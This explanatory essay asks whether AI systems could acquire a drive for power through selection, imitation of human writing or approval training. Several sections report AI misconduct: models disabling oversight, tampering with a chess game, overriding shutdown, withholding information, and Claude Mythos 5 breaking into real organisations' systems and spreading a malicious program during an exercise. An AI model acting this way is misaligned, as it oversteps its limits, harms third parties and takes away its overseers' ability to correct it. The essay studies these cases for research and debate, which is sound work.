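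In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals only by what they could see, and that excessive caution about nuclear power led to many deaths. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some went feral, he would expect a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of civilisation.

The disagreement is largely about who controls copying and what they select for, and one doesn't determine the other. People may have full control over copying and still choose systems that gather power, because such systems make money. A program that spreads without human control may do so simply by copying itself quickly, with no drive to rule people. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and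 ecosystems until someone can measure where a given system falls. One could start by counting how many of the copies in use exist because a person approved them, and recording what that person checked.

### Would selection produce a power drive?

Even an ecosystem of AI systems would produce a drive for power only if it met the same five requirements as human evolution. The systems would have to differ in how much they wanted power and pass those differences on to their successors. Those that wanted power more would have to get more of it, and leave more copies because they had it. The motive would have to spread because of this advantage, not as a side effect of something else.

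AI systems differ in how far they will overstep limits. In September 2026, Anthropic compared several of its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In a simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These results show differences in recklessness, which isn't the same as wanting power. The drop also suggests that developers can change a disposition a great deal from one version to the next, whereas dog breeders usually need many generations. A trait that developers can retrain so easily is less likely to build up over many versions, unless they fail to notice it or don't mind it.

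The link between gaining power and being copied looks weakest. A male baboon who becomes alpha fathers more infants, but an AI agent doesn't create more agents like itself just by taking control of a firm's accounts. The developer decides what to build next based on test results and sales across millions of uses. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. The link would be much stronger if agents could buy computing power and run copies of themselves, or if they had much influence over the design of their successors.

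Power-seeking behaviour could also spread as a by-product of selection for persistence. Customers pay for finished work, so developers favour agents that don't give up. Such an agent may collect passwords and permissions as it works, but it might have no use for them once the job is done.

### Ambition learned from text

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, which includes presidents' memoirs, advice on office politics and many stories about usurpers. Developers then train it further to be helpful and follow rules. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) consider it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, just as they copy other kinds of planning.

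If evolution gave people a drive for power, AI systems could acquire it from human writing, without any selection among the systems. People have written about this drive, and a model that learned to continue their sentences might also learn to act as they do. The same would be true if people had learned the drive from each other, so finding it in a model would not show where the human drive came from.

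Human writing also contains the opposite lesson. The training data presumably includes the ethnographies that describe !Kung hunters mocking a boaster, as well as many stories in which the tyrant comes to a bad end. A model that learned from both could write like a tyrant or like the people who overthrow him. Its behaviour would depend on which character the situation called for and on what the developers encouraged afterwards.

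That later training may change a model only superficially. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies they had learned from text. It also argues that what people write about AI affects how models behave. A model trained on thousands of stories about machines seizing power may treat this as normal behaviour for a machine. If so, some of the drive for power in AI systems could come from people's fears about machines rather than from human ambition.

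### What approval adds and removes

Much of the later training makes a model more likely to give answers that score well with people, or with other models standing in for them. Bossy or grasping answers presumably score badly, so this training could remove ambition that the model picked up from text, or it could remove only the visible signs of that ambition.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes describes how the result might differ from human conscience. He imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would want her to notice it following the rules, rather than take pride in following them. That desire would give it no reason to follow them when she is out of the room. In people, Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked by others,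 also responds to imagined reactions. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may hand it in because she imagines what her friends would think of her if she kept it.

Byrnes contrasts people with ruthless planners, which choose actions only for their results. A person who saves up for a car usually feels proud each time she puts money aside, and may tell her friends how it is going. A ruthless planner would save only because saving leads to a car. If stealing one worked better, other people's disapproval would matter to it only as a practical obstacle. It would seek power whenever power was useful and treat people like any other mechanism, but it wouldn't enjoy giving orders.

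Approval Reward also makes people seek credit, so a machine that had it might be kinder than a ruthless planner but vainer. It would want esteem rather than power over people for its own sake.

Byrnes thinks language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. He doesn't know whether this would last as they became more powerful. He expects the most capable future systems to learn mainly by trial and error rather than imitation, and thinks they would lack Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Current models already combine imitation with trial and error, since developers also reward them for completing tasks. More reward training could make them more like planners and less like the people whose writing they learned from.

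### What current models do

Until 2026, most of the evidence came from staged experiments. In one that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled a mechanism for overseeing them. In another, models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board, especially after researchers told them they could not win by normal play. While working through maths problems, some models also overwrote a command to shut down.

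OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that its model o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information 13% of the time in such tests, and 0.4% of the time after OpenAI trained it to reason about a rule against scheming. Domestication seems to have worked here, but OpenAI warns that models may be getting better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement. The company also said it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly begin scheming in very harmful ways.

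Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of jumbled requests for an orange.

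Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming share some of the same faults. The studies rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, and describe models in words that assume they have intentions. Telling a model that nothing matters except the goal may work much like a trainer's hand moving towards the right sign. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, but they want evidence that would convince a skeptic.

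The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are harder to dismiss in this way, because nobody had designed them to bring out misbehaviour. Claude models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Four times, they broke into real organisations' systems.

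Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to set up an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it used a free email service, opened an account with a public library of software and uploaded a malicious program. Fifteen systems installed the program, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating that this was a simulation. When researchers later replayed parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

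Anthropic attributed the models' behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. A person who stole passwords to finish a puzzle would be dangerous, but we wouldn't call her power-hungry. The models also sought access because the exercise told them to break into computers.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* offers a different kind of evidence. It reports that models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later versions, and that in some cases they describe those versions as their future selves.

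This matters for the argument about breeding, because a dog can't behave well in order to influence what its puppies will be like. A model that succeeded in shaping its successors would take some control over what later models are like away from its developers. But it might do this only to protect a goal, which is different from wanting power. If the goal was to obey people, protecting it would make later models easier to control.

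### A drive, a means or a role

Mythos 5's search for money and passwords has at least three possible explanations. It may have acquired a liking for access to other people's systems, wanted access only to finish the exercise, or been playing a hacker in a story. The last would fit its repeated statements that nothing was real. *Instrumental succession* favors this kind of explanation for most reports of self-preservation in AI systems, and treats them as imitation of people in the training text. Boudry adds that a model will also declare undying love if someone puts it in a romance. Role play can still do harm, since the fifteen systems that installed the program were real.

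Asking a model about its motives doesn't settle whether it has such a drive. Anthropic at first accepted that Claude believed it was in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its replies. Human writing is full of plausible reasons for doing things, so a model that learns from it can produce a suitable motive for almost any action.

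Researchers could learn more from an agent's behaviour by changing one thing at a time. They could let the agent finish its task, leave it running with all the access it had collected, and see whether it sought more. To test for role play, they could present the same choice in a dull setting, such as reconciling invoices, without any hint of hackers or rogue machines. If the agent took access only when those hints were present, it was probably playing a role.

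Researchers could test whether an agent learned ambition from people by training two otherwise similar models, one on unfiltered text and the other on text without stories of conquest, office politics or machines that rebel. If both models gathered power when it was useful and gave it up afterwards, imitation would not be needed to explain the behavior. If only the model trained on unfiltered text kept power it had no use for, it probably learned to do so from human writing. The comparison would be expensive, and removing every trace of ambition might leave little text to train on.
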